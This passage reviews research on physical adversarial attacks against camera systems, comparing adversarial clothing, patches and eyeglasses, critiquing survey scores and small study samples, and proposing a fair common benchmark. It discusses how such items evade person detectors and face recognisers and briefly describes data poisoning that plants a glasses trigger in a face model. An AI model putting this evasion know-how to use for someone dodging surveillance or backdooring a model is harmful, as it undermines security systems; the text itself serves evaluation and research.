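Some surveys compare attacks without scoring them. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* describes 94 attacks by features such as the attacker's knowledge, the type of physical test and whether the pattern transfers, and calls for standard benchmarks. Wei and colleagues go further and rate them. (They aren't the Wei, Pu and colleagues whose survey defined physical attacks at the start.)

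In the first version of their survey, from September 2022, Wei and colleagues gave each carrier stars for three qualities:

| Carrier | Papers | Effectiveness | Stealth | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clothing | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eyeglasses | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The eyeglass row is based entirely on Sharif and colleagues' 2016 paper, so clothing's apparently large lead doesn't show how it compares with eyeglasses in general. The two stars for stealth rate only that paper's frames, which the survey calls strange and conspicuous. The score doesn't include the later frames that Sharif and colleagues based on real designs.

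The 2024 version replaces the stars with a score called hiPAA, which is a weighted sum of six components, each between 0 and 1. It rates individual attacks, so we can average the results for the nine clothing methods and three eyeglass methods it lists:

| Component | Weight | How Wei and colleagues measure it | Clothing | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.3 | Share of the model's accuracy lost | 0.69 | 0.98 |
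| Robustness | 0.2 | How many of six factors the attack's creators considered | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Stealthiness | 0.2 | Ratings by 30 people | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetics | 0.1 | Ratings by the same people | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Practicability | 0.1 | Ratings by the same people | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Economics | 0.1 | Reported or estimated cost | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Total | 1.0 | Weighted sum | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Eyeglasses now score slightly higher than clothing, but only because of the weight given to effectiveness. With equal weights for all six components, eyeglasses still lead by 0.72 to 0.69. If effectiveness is removed and the other weights keep the same proportions, clothing leads by 0.69 to 0.62. Clothing moves ahead when the weight on effectiveness falls below about 0.2. There is a good case for leaving effectiveness out of this comparison, because the clothing scores come from person detection and the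 eyeglass scores from face recognition.

The averages depend as much on the choice of papers as on the weights, so a gap of 0.04 between the clothing and eyeglass averages means very little. One of the nine clothing methods is a thermal suit, and another existed only as a computer rendering. Without these two, the clothing average rises to 0.71. Without the weakest of the three eyeglass attacks, the eyeglass average rises to 0.79. The highest-scoring method in either group is the AdvCaT camouflage, at 0.89.

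Several of the components are also questionable. The robustness score counts how many factors researchers considered but doesn't measure how well the attack coped with them. The repeatable clothing texture from 2022 gets a perfect 1.00, although its success rate fell from 79.1% to 25.7% as the distance increased from 1.6 m to 7 m. Seven of the nine clothing methods have the same practicability score, 0.81, so the raters were probably judging the idea of a printed garment rather than the specific design.

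The effectiveness scores may also contain a mistake. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt gets 0.43, which is the share of frames in which YOLOv2 still detected the wearer. The shirt hid the wearer in 57% of frames, so the formula should give about 0.56. Correcting this would hardly change the clothing average.

The score also has no component for how much the attacker knows, whether other people can wear the same item, or whether the attack still works after an update. Transfer between models counts only as one of the six robustness factors. A pair of glasses that works for one person against one known model can therefore score very well. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed weights don't suit every situation, and that readers should treat the effectiveness scores with caution because the original papers used different data and measures.

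### How many people take part

Most physical tests involve very few people. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven papers on adversarial hats, clothing and eyewear, with particular attention to those that had received a lot of press coverage. The sample sizes in six of the papers were ten, five, five, three, one and one, for a total of 25 people. In the seventh, Thys and colleagues didn't report how many people held their cardboard patch.

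One of the two eyewear papers, with five participants, studied a different attack, data poisoning, in which the attacker slips altered pictures into a model's training data so that the finished model responds to a particular pair of glasses. This changes the model itself, whereas an adversarial pattern fools a model the attacker hasn't altered. Without that paper, the total is 20 participants.

None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval. Albert and colleagues suggest that because the researchers often tested the items on themselves or their friends, they may not have thought of the wearers as study participants. Only one paper discussed possible harm. The researchers in that study had avoided recruiting many volunteers because their cap shone infrared light at the wearer's face.

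The samples were also narrow. Three of the seven papers reported participants' gender, two reported age and one reported race. Clothing studies rarely varied the wearer's height and weight. Albert and colleagues argue that researchers should include the people most exposed to surveillance, such as Black people and transgender people, who may have the most reason to rely on these items. The criticism is fair, but they favoured well-publicised papers, so the seven may not represent the whole field.

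Small samples limit what even a perfect result can tell us. Suppose an attack works for all n people who try it. The largest share p of the population for whom it could plausibly fail, at the usual 95% confidence level, is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For three wearers, p is 63%, because an attack that fails for 63% of people would still work for all three randomly chosen wearers about one time in twenty. For five wearers p is 45%, and for ten it is 26%. To get p below 5%, researchers would need the attack to work for all 59 people in a test. These figures assume that the wearers are a random sample, which a group of colleagues isn't.

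The clothing studies of 2025 and 2026 that report their number of participants still had few. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* used two actors aged 22 to 28, and Zhu and colleagues had five volunteers for their visible-thermal clothes. Wang and colleagues don't give a number in the main text of their *AdvTiles* paper. Recent studies of attacks on face recognition have been somewhat larger, with five people holding phones, ten wearing forehead patches and 20 wearing face paint.

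Ethical oversight has improved more than sample size. An ethics committee approved the study with two actors, and an institutional review board approved Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Researchers also collect far more footage than before. Zhu and colleagues, for example, had about 1,000 pairs of images for each of their five volunteers. These images give a precise success rate for those five people but are weak evidence of how well the attack would work for someone with a different build.

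### Why success rates can't be ranked across tasks

Sharif and colleagues' later glasses dodged recognition in 97% of video frames, while Xu and colleagues' T-shirt hid its wearer in 57%. These rates measure success at different tasks, so they don't show that the glasses are the better attack. The glasses had to make a face recogniser choose the wrong name from a list of at most 143, for people who stood near a camera and looked roughly towards it. The T-shirt had to stop a detector from reporting a whole person who was walking around.

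Evading a face recogniser protects the wearer differently from evading a person detector. A wearer who evades the recogniser still appears on screen with a box around them, and a guard can follow that box from camera to camera. Evading the person detector removes the box, but a system that detects faces separately may still identify the wearer.

Differences in test distance also make results harder to compare. Researchers test clothing at several metres and eyewear at close range, because each pattern must fill enough pixels in the image. With the surveillance camera described earlier, whose focal length is about 1,000 pixels, a face 16 cm wide spans 320 pixels at 0.5 m but only 23 at 7 m. In a square image of the face at 7 m, frames covering 6.5% of the area would fill about 34 pixels. The recogniser might well fail to name the wearer at that distance, but it might also fail if the wearer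 had no glasses on.

No single threshold would put the attacks on an equal footing either, because a stricter one helps with hiding and dodging but hurts impersonation.

### What a fair common test would hold fixed

Comparing carriers within one task is fairly easy. Zhu and colleagues recorded volunteers holding an earlier team's patch in some videos and wearing the new clothes in others, with the same cameras and detectors. The patch succeeded in 21.0% to 33.4% of cases and the clothes in 61.2% to 79.2%. Because the setup was the same, these figures can be compared more directly than figures from two separate papers, although the team that designed the clothes also ran the test.

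A test that includes glasses would need one complete system that finds people, tracks them, crops their faces and searches for those faces in a fixed collection of photographs. Each participant would walk the same route past the same cameras, in the same light, three times in random order: once in a plain shirt and plain glasses, once with only the shirt patterned, and once with only the glasses patterned. The plain items should have the same size and shape as the patterned ones, so that any difference in the results comes from the pattern. A hand-held board would need a plain version too.

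For each walk, the researchers would record whether the system reported a person at any point and whether it returned the right name. A shirt that hid the body from the person detector but left the face recognisable would then succeed on the first measure and fail on the second. Scoring whole walks would also avoid counting hundreds of nearly identical frames as separate successes.

The organisers should choose the software version, image size, thresholds and scoring rules before seeing any results, and keep them the same throughout. Every attacker should get the same information and resources, for example one public model, 1,000 queries and a week of computing. Otherwise a shirt designed with white-box access might beat glasses designed with black-box access simply because the shirt's designer knew more about the model.

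An independent team should run the test on at least 60 people of different builds, ages and skin tones, none of whom helped design the patterns. It could place staff along the route and ask them afterwards whether anyone looked suspicious. The same people could then repeat the walks six months later, after the clothes had been washed and the operator had updated the software.
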